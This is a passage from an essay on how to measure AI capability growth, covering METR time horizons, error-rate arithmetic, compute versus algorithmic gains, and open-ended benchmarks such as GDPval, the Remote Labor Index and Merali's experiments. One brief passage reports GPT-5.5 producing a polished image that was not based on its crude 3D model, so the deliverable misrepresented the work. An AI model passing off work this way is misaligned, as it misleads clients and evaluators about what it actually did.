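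Next, METR hires software engineers and other professionals to do the tasks and times them. About four people attempt a typical task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt can't dominate. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable time and used an expert's estimate instead. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing fastest, and let them search the web, but didn't let them use AI assistants on most tasks.

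The models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. How long a model takes doesn't count, so one that finishes a two-hour task in five minutes gets the same credit as one that needs all day.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

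Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long (a β of about 0.69). Its odds are 1:2 on a two-hour task, or a 33% chance. They are 2:1 on a 30-minute task and 4:1 on a 15-minute task. Odds of 4:1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A headline that gives only the 60-minute horizon can mislead someone who needs reliable work.

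### Horizons and doubling times so far

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has a horizon of 39 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes, or about twelve hours.

The original study put the doubling time at about seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. On the new set, horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. Since 2023 they have doubled every 131 days (107 to 161).

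Extrapolations depend heavily on which of these rates one uses. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, the rate in Kwa and colleagues' study, that would take 4.8 years from o1's release, until late 2029. At 131 days, it would take under three years, until late 2027. The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons matters less here because the original study found the same doubling time for both.

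METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last point on METR's plot is Claude Mythos, from May 2026. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, METR gives that model's horizon only as at least 16 hours, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Tadepalli found that only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have lengths based on people's actual times, and that the longest measured length is 18.5 hours. So nobody can tell from these tasks whether the latest models' horizons have doubled again.

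The tasks also cover a narrow kind of work. METR scores them for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average is 3.2 and none scores above 8, because the tasks have a clear scope, are marked automatically and need little outside context. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with weaker data. The horizon has little meaning unless the time a task takes people predicts whether a model will succeed. On questions about videos it hardly did, and METR concluded that the measure wasn't sound there.

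### How a small gain in accuracy doubles the length

Toby Ord proposed that models fail more often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If so, a model's chance of completing a task halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. That amount is the model's 50% time horizon.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with separate steps, and it is the same as for the ten-token answers that had to be entirely correct. If each step has an independent chance e of a fatal error, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the 50% point, set this equal to one half and take logarithms:

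n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

The approximation works when e is small. It makes the length inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length.

| Error rate per step | Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 95% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

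Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% doubles the length of task it can finish, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%. On a test of single steps, the first gain is five points and the second is half a point. Ever smaller gains on such a test can therefore mean steady doublings in task length.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument and tested part of it. They wanted a task that required no knowledge or planning, so that it would test only the ability to keep going without a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

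Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best open model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit shrank as models grew, but they had at most four sizes from any one family and declined to fit a scaling law.

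But the error rate wasn't constant. To see why accuracy fell as the task went on, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made afterwards. Larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In a last experiment, the researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get about one in 10,000 steps wrong and Claude about one in 1,900, which are per-step accuracies of roughly 99.99% and 99.95%. Few tests could detect that difference, but it lets GPT-5 handle a list five times as long as Claude's.

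A model that halves its error rate per step doubles its task length, and both are measured on ratio scales, but its accuracy hardly changes. How useful this improvement is depends partly on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a job takes 138 steps and errors come to light only when a person checks the result. A model with a 0.5% error rate finishes correctly half the time, so it needs an average of two attempts, or 276 steps. A model with a 1% error rate finishes correctly only a quarter of the time, so it needs an average of four attempts, or 552 steps. Adding a check at the halfway point brings the second model down to 276 steps too, because it then needs an average of two attempts at each half.

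Doubling the horizon may save a supervisor a little time when checking is easy, but it may determine whether the model is usable at all when nobody can check until the end or a mistake does immediate damage. "Twice the length" is an exact statement about unsupervised work, and someone who wants that kind of work has good reason to count it as a large gain, but it doesn't mean the model has twice as much knowledge or judgement.

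There is also evidence that failures depend more on the particular task than on bad luck at individual steps. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the outcome of each run depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore tends to complete some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance at each. Some failures come from what a task requires, and fewer errors on routine steps won't necessarily fix them.

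### Whether twice the length is twice the capability

Lewis objects that the horizon gives absurd results if it is treated as proportional to capability. On that scale, the routine update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (a gain of 426 minutes) would be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

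Lewis himself wonders whether his example is unfair, because the margins of error are wide at this end of the scale, and on the 80% horizon the same update was only about 40% as large as everything before it. Exponential growth can also produce an increase larger than everything before it, as when the money in an account more than doubles in a year. But this defends only the measurement of task length, which Lewis hadn't attacked. It gives no reason to think that capability grows in proportion to task length, as the value of an account grows in proportion to the number of dollars in it.

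The comparison stays just as odd if real-world capability is some fixed fraction of the horizon, as people commonly suggest when they say the horizon shouldn't be taken literally. If every horizon is divided by ten, Opus 4.6 gained 42.6 minutes on an earlier total of 29.3 minutes. Removing the oddity requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one.

Lewis offers a reason for doing that. Perhaps the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

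time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

A child who hasn't learned the times tables might take a minute to work out a product that an adult recalls at once. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. Few people would say that their abilities differ by factors of hundreds, as their times do. Psychologists who model how long test-takers spend on questions often use an equation that relates ability to the logarithm of time, and METR's own timings vary from person to person by multiples. If the equation is right, each doubling of the horizon adds an equal amount of ability, so exponential growth in the horizon means linear growth in ability. On METR's tasks, each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved.

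The equation also implies that a task's length depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers did some tasks, taken from work on METR's code, about ten times faster than the people it had hired to be timed. Using experts' times for the whole set would shorten every horizon. If it shortened them all by the same factor, the doublings would stay the same, because the ratios between horizons would not change. The doublings would change only if expertise sped up long tasks by a different factor than short ones.

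One can still defend time as the right unit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them. Lewis accepts that this isn't a crazy proposal, but points out that anyone who adopts it has to apply it to people too, which means saying that a doctoral student is many thousands of times better at mathematics than a five-year-old. A model could then be 100 times better than the average expert in a field and still be far from the best human work. For example, an average physicist in 1915 might have needed an extremely long time to discover general relativity.

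A remark by Kwa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They expect artificial general intelligence to have an infinite time horizon, since it could complete tasks of any length that people can, but they add that this wouldn't make it arbitrarily capable. If a system with finite ability can have an infinite horizon, then horizon can't be proportional to ability at every level, and at some point it must grow much faster than ability does.

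METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption within the range METR has already measured by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models. The curve was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was on average barely harder for the models than a two-minute one. Their version predicted results it hadn't been fitted to better than METR's did on all twelve measures they tried.

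A model can therefore cross the flat stretch with little improvement. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. In their fitted results, a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon, nearly two doublings apart, have similar chances of success on tasks of every length. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over the whole period, but they see no reason to expect that longer tasks, once somebody writes them, will continue the straight part of the curve.

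They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and found that METR's published horizons match an exponential function of these abilities almost perfectly. METR's plot may therefore be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of task length, although it is labelled in minutes. As with the Epoch index, it remains unclear whether capability is more like the ability score or its exponential.

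Tadepalli tries to connect the horizon to something that matters in itself, the share of AI research work that AI can do. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. In METR's task set, the share of work hours in tasks longer than t falls roughly as t to the power −1.31 when t is above four hours. In that range, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 50% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%, and the next to 8%.

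On that account, a doubling of task length has a definite value, but it doesn't double the share of work that is automated. In the example, that share rises from 50% to 80% to 92%. The exponent is also uncertain, and over the range that Tadepalli considers, a doubling automates anywhere from 30% to 73% of the remaining work. METR chose its tasks partly because they were easy to grade, so the hours in its set may be distributed differently from those in a real research laboratory.

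### A different curve through the same data

Past doublings of the horizon are a poor guide to future ones if its growth is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. METR had tried one and found the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

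Their S-curve fitted the horizons with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap doesn't settle which curve is better, because they measured errors in minutes. Missing by ten minutes counts the same for a model with a four-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, so the few latest models dominate the result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They present it to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and don't claim to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

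Later models have not followed this curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The curve should therefore level off at roughly four or five hours, but Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours.

Ge and colleagues also make a more general argument, which this doesn't undermine. They suggest that progress comes from separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, whose effects multiply. Larger base models drove the early growth, and when those gains slowed, training models to reason in writing drove further growth. Growth can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, but would stop if they didn't. A version of their model with these two technologies puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.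 The best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to show whether growth has slowed since then.

Lewis suspects that the apparent speed-up in 2024 comes partly from the choice of tasks, as he does with the Epoch index. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may separate good models from weaker ones more sharply. As a sign that the two parts fit together badly, he reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it had failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The doubling time since 2023 may partly reflect this mismatch between the short and long tasks.

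### How much of the growth comes from compute

Like the doublings in Schmidt's forecast, these are doublings over time, during which developers spent far more compute and improved their methods as well.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to separate the two. They needed models that differ in training compute but not in method, and chose two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. For the Llama models they measured horizons on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does. For the rest they inferred horizons from scores on other tests. On a graph with logarithmic axes, horizon against compute came out close to a straight line, with a slope of about 0.454:

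horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or about 1.37. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 82 minutes. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

By this estimate, doubling the compute produces much less than a doubling, even on the measure most favourable to the claim. The estimate comes from two families of models that are now old, and the line bends downwards slightly at the top, so the return may shrink as models grow. Like the estimate from the Epoch index, this one doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because the Llama models were all trained on the same text, which is also one likely reason for the bend. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss.

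The slope can be used to estimate how much better methods contributed. Training compute for leading models has grown by about 4.5 times a year, which would have doubled the horizon about once a year if methods had not changed. Horizons doubled nearly twice as fast. To account for the difference, better algorithms would need to be worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year (95% confidence interval: about 2 to 37). Because this figure is a remainder, it includes anything that lengthened horizons without adding training compute, such as reinforcement learning on better tasks or letting models write longer reasoning before they act.

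Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI research could speed itself up with a fixed stock of computers, so he estimated the share of horizon growth that comes from software alone. His figure is 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%. He credits it to Whitfill and colleagues, but he calculated it himself from their estimates. In logarithms, algorithms add 1.27 a year and compute adds 1.50, so algorithms supply 1.27 of the total 2.77. He gets 52% from a similar breakdown of the Epoch index and 40% if he uses an older estimate of algorithmic progress. All three figures are imprecise, but they are consistent with a roughly even split between compute and algorithms.

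Compute and algorithms may not be separate causes, however. Developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's total compute for research and development, including experiments, against the horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. Each doubling of compute came with about one doubling of the horizon.

This is the closest the evidence comes to a doubling of inputs that doubles a measure of what models can do. But the relationship describes a whole company over seven years, during which the number of researchers also grew and methods improved throughout the industry. A developer who doubles the compute for a single training run and changes nothing else should expect a gain nearer to 37%. To treat the company-wide relationship as causal, Whitfill and colleagues had to assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute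 for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, human or artificial. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems will speed up the search for better algorithms.

If they are right, slower growth in compute would slow the growth of the horizon in proportion. They used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly after about 2028, to calculate when models would reach a one-month horizon. The slowdown delayed that date from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. When they allowed for the bend in the line, the delay for even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

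## What can be measured on open-ended tasks

METR can measure a time horizon because a program marks every result as a success or a failure. Most paid work has no such program, so a sceptic can accept METR's doublings and still argue that no clear metric shows open-ended work improving twofold when models get more data and compute.

### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended if it has no answer key and no best result. An answer key is any procedure, fixed in advance, for checking whether a result is right without anyone judging its quality. A task has no best result if a better one is always possible.

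Proving a stated theorem is not an open-ended task, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The theorem may have many proofs, and nobody may know one beforehand, but the procedure for checking them already exists. "Twice as good" can therefore mean proving twice as many theorems from a fixed list. Whether a task is open-ended doesn't depend on how hard it is. A proof can take a century to find, while a birthday message, which is open-ended, takes a minute to write. The mathematician's task becomes open-ended if somebody asks for an illuminating proof or for a theorem worth proving.

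Suppose instead that a headphone maker wants a report on whether to launch a cheaper model. Anyone can check the report's sums and look up competitors' prices. But no procedure can determine whether it asks the right questions or gives the risks their proper weight, and even a good report could always be clearer or more perceptive. Two competent readers may disagree about its quality, though both can judge it the same afternoon they receive it.

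A research programme is open-ended in the same way, and its results take years to judge. Tests of AI mostly avoid such work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from freelance jobs, excludes all work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on tasks from its authors' own organisation, including planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average across all the tasks. Evaluators can mark a research plan the day it is finished, but the marks don't show whether the research would discover anything or whether anybody would use it.

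### Judges in place of an answer key

The simplest substitute for an answer key is to show people two results and ask which they prefer. As with chess ratings, "twice as good" then means twice the odds of winning the vote. The votes don't show whether either result was good enough to use.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures performance on open-ended tasks by comparing a model's work with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with 14 years' experience on average. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation for a client. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess, because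 the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good.

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review of such tests, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

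From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro, the share of work that matched or beat a professional's rose 5.4-fold to 74%, and the odds rose about 18-fold. The share can't double again because it can't exceed 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues say the measure has no upper limit, since they can replace the professionals' work with a stronger model's once the models win too often. But scores against that model wouldn't be on the same scale as scores against professionals.

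The treatment of ties also matters. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while a different setting of GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. If ties count as successes, the two are almost level, at 74% and 71%. If only wins count, GPT-5.2 Pro's score is 20% higher.

Disagreement among the experts limits how large a gap the score can show. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Suppose, ignoring ties, that every comparison has a right verdict and that each expert independently finds it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 71% when q is about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of the comparisons, so its measured odds of winning could not exceed about 4.7 to one. Once a model wins most comparisons, further improvement hardly changes its score.

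Some comparisons may also have no right verdict. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert choosing between a better-looking report and a more accurate one must decide how much weight to give each quality, and clients would weigh them differently. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the experts made these choices, including whether they judged as a paying customer would or by superficial features.

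Grading by human experts is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares the models' work. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rating, 1890. As Brand and Burnham point out, this version leaves out the professionals' work, so the ratings can't show how often a model would match a human.

### Whether a client would accept the work

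The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

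The researchers had tried marking the work against detailed checklists, but found that a result could satisfy the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Any rubric for open-ended work has this weakness. Doubling the score is a measurable change, but the score depends on what the person who wrote the list chose to reward and how finely they divided the marks.

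When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent (a model that can use files and programs on its own) completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In the latest results, from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.)

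The best automation rate thus doubled more than twice within a year. This is a doubling on a ratio scale, and it counts work that a client would accept, which is close to what people care about. It's probably the strongest piece of evidence against the sceptic's premise. But the measure only counts projects that pass, so a report that barely passes counts the same as a brilliant one. Most projects still failed, including all three of the Fable 5 examples that the Center chose to display. One was an engagement ring design that looked much better than earlier models' attempts but had crudely rounded prongs.

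Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that the evaluators would agree about borderline work, where most of the interesting cases will be as models improve. Nearly every project was failing at the time, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time.

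The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, and the results show that a measure can rank models well but get the ratios between them wrong. The researchers set the judge's standard so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human verdicts, then gave it the work of two models it hadn't seen. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models agreed well with the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But its pass rates imply that the newer models were about six times as good as the earlier ones, whereas the human verdicts imply a factor of about 2 to 2.5.

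Judging this work was difficult partly because it requires using professional software properly, and AI agents are still poor at that. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The model was crude and misshapen, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. An evaluator had to open the model to notice the problem.

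METR's method doesn't suit these projects, because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models failed at some fairly quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. A doubling of the time horizon on software tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for freelance work in general.

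Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would leave much of a professional's work untested. Brand and Burnham observe that both benchmarks give the model complete instructions and everything it needs, with no client to question and no office politics to understand. They expect AI that scores highly to change how people work, with more time spent delegating and checking, but they don't think high scores would show that AI can do the whole job.

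### Time saved and work produced

Time is a natural measure for a manager who already knows what counts as good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model for a result, reviews it, asks again if it isn't satisfactory, and finally does the work unaided if nothing has come of it. With only one attempt, the average time is

r + (1 − p)H

where H is the time the expert needs alone, r is the time it takes to get and review the model's attempt, and p is the chance that the attempt is satisfactory.

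This example assumes that H is seven hours, r is one hour, and an attempt is satisfactory as often as the GDPval experts rated the model's work at least equal to the professional's. With Claude Opus 4.1, the average task would then take 4.7 hours, making the expert 1.5 times as fast. With GPT-5.2 Pro, it would take 2.8 hours, making the expert 2.5 times as fast. The expert's speed doubles when p reaches about 64%. A flawless model would make the expert only seven times as fast, because reviewing would still take an hour. "Twice as fast" is exact here, but it describes a person and a model working together, and it depends as much on how long the checking takes as on the model.

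Counting what people produce is even easier, but the counts are also easier to misread. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the two followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the tokens would produce about 7% more experiments. Naam calculates that with an exponent of 0.1, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input.

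Two points aren't enough to establish a power law, and experiments need their own computing hardware, so a shortage might have limited how many were run. But the comparison shows how misleading a count of activity can be, since the number of tokens doubled nearly seven times while the number of experiments less than doubled. The number of experiments is also only a measure of activity. A team could run twice as many without learning more, or learn more from the same number by choosing them better.

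### What money measures

Money has a true zero, and a firm that buys reports to increase its profits may care about nothing else. For that firm, a report that adds twice as much profit is twice as good.

The Remote Labor Index includes a measure of this kind. Besides the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues record the dollars earned, the total that professionals charged for the projects the AI completed. The whole set is worth $143,991. Half the projects cost $200 or less, while the most expensive cost more than $10,000, so one large project can count for as much as fifty typical ones. A model could double its automation rate by completing more cheap projects but add little to its earnings.

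They also calculate what they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of getting the whole set of projects done:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

For each project, H is what the professional charged and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that succeeded, or infinity if none did. Suppose one freelancer charges a client $200 for a logo and another charges $1,000 for an animated advertisement. If an AI can do only the logo, for $20, the total falls from $1,200 to $1,020, and autoflation is 15%. If it can do only the advertisement, also for $20, autoflation is 82%. The automation rate is 50% in both cases. Halving the AI's price for the logo to $10 would raise autoflation only from 15% to 15.8%.

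Both measures value the work at what people used to charge for it, but clients may well pay less once an AI can do the same job. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hurting its contracts worth $500 or less. Clients who once paid somebody to translate a document or design a poster now do it themselves with a chatbot. In this market, spending falls as AI becomes more capable, so lower spending doesn't mean that the work matters less.

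Even where demand is growing, the measured growth depends on whether we count contracts or revenue. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but average revenue per contract fell 13%, so total revenue rose only about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study carried out with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. This may be compatible with the fall in revenue per contract, because the two findings cover different groups of projects. But if a project has a larger budget because it involves more hours, the extra money doesn't show that the work is better.

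Huxiu also mentions a senior marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour. That doubling matters to the consultant, but we can't tell from the income alone how much of it came from the model's ability and how much from the consultant's judgement and reputation.

### How much of the credit goes to data and compute

Some measures of open-ended work have doubled, so the sceptic starts from a false premise if they assume that none have. It's much harder to show that more data or compute caused the doubling.

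The Remote Labor Index's testing conditions changed along with the models. Brand and Burnham report that in the original tests each agent had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the latest results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. It also used a separate AI critic to examine each result and send it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Some of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, but the results don't show how much.

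Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 avoids most of this problem, because both ran in the same software. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many of the 240 projects, about 38 against about 20, but these counts are small. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official table of results, gives no confidence interval. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.2. Even an exact doubling would show only that the newer model is better, not whether Anthropic improved it with more text, more compute or better methods.

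GDPval provides a small example of improvement without extra training. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 longer instructions, which told it to check its work and view its files as images before submitting them. The black squares that had disfigured more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its success rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points.

To measure what compute contributes, researchers need to compare models whose training compute is known, using the same tasks and the same judges. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has come closest to doing this.

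### Merali's experiments with professionals

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The texts included a speech about the harvest, an economics abstract and a piece of literary prose, and each took about ten minutes. Translation is open-ended, though less so than writing a product report. Some errors, such as a wrong number, are clear, but there is no answer key for choosing between two good translations of a line of fiction.

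Each translator first translated one text alone, to measure their skill. Merali then randomly assigned them to translate five more texts either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale. Participants got $10 for finishing, plus $2 for every text with an average grade of at least 6. Graders could also earn a bonus for giving grades close to those of the other graders.

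Access to a model cut translators' average time from 601 seconds to 414. More importantly, translators worked faster, got better grades and earned more per minute when their model had been trained with more compute. Merali found this by fitting a line relating each outcome to the logarithm of the model's training compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the exercise with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report, evaluating a supplier's contract or preparing slides, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert in their field rated it at least 5 out of 7. This time, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced without human help on the analytical and writing tasks.

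| Outcome | For ten times the training compute | For twice the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' time per text | 12.3% less | about 4% less |
| Translators' grades (out of 7) | 0.25 higher | about 0.08 higher |
| Translators' earnings per minute | 16.1% more | about 5% more |
| Business professionals' time per task | about 6% less | about 2% less |
| Business professionals' grades with AI | no clear change | no clear change |
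| Grades of the models' unaided work | 0.51 higher | about 0.15 higher |

The last column converts Merali's results to a doubling, on the assumption that each doubling has the same effect.

None of these outcomes comes close to doubling when compute doubles. If the translators' gains compound, doubling their earnings per minute would take about 40,000 times the compute. If each tenfold increase in compute instead adds the same 19 cents a minute, doubling would take more than a million times the compute. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the compute used for the models in the experiment varied by only a little over a hundredfold.

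The translation results may also be less reliable than they look. The 12.3% comes from a fit to time in seconds, and Merali's alternative fit, to the logarithm of time, gives about 9%. The effect also varied widely between translators. Ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1% for those who had been slower than the median on the first text, but by only 4.9% for the faster half. The 13 models also differed in more than compute. Larger models tend to be newer, so some of the benefit probably comes from better methods. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more training text from that of more parameters.

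In the later experiment, Merali found that each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task, and he attributed 56% of that reduction to compute and the rest to better algorithms. But the effect of compute on time had a p-value of 0.31, which means that an effect at least this large would appear about three times in ten even if compute made no difference. The margin of error includes both no effect and the 12.3% he had found for translators, so the estimate is too uncertain to support such a precise split between compute and algorithms.

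One outcome in the later experiment, earnings per minute, did more than double. People with any AI model earned $1.79 per minute, about 2.5 times the $0.73 earned by those without. This gain came from having AI at all, and its size depends on the pay rule. The average grade rose only from 3.32 to 3.91, but a result graded 5 paid twice as much as one graded 4. Without the bonuses, earnings per minute rose by 81%. The benefit was concentrated in analysis and writing. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain in earnings was small enough to be due to chance. However, participants could use the models only through a basic chat window, which probably held back the newer ones.

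So the premise holds in a narrower form. In experiments that measured the effect of training compute on open-ended work, doubling compute brought gains of a few per cent, and no experiment here isolates the effect of more data. But the table suggests that measuring the productivity of people who use a model can hide much of the model's improvement. Without human help, the strongest models got average grades above 6. On the same kinds of task, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Since a grade of 5 was enough for the bonus, many people with the strongest models would probably have earned more by submitting the draft unchanged.

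## How much prediction error falls when training data and compute double

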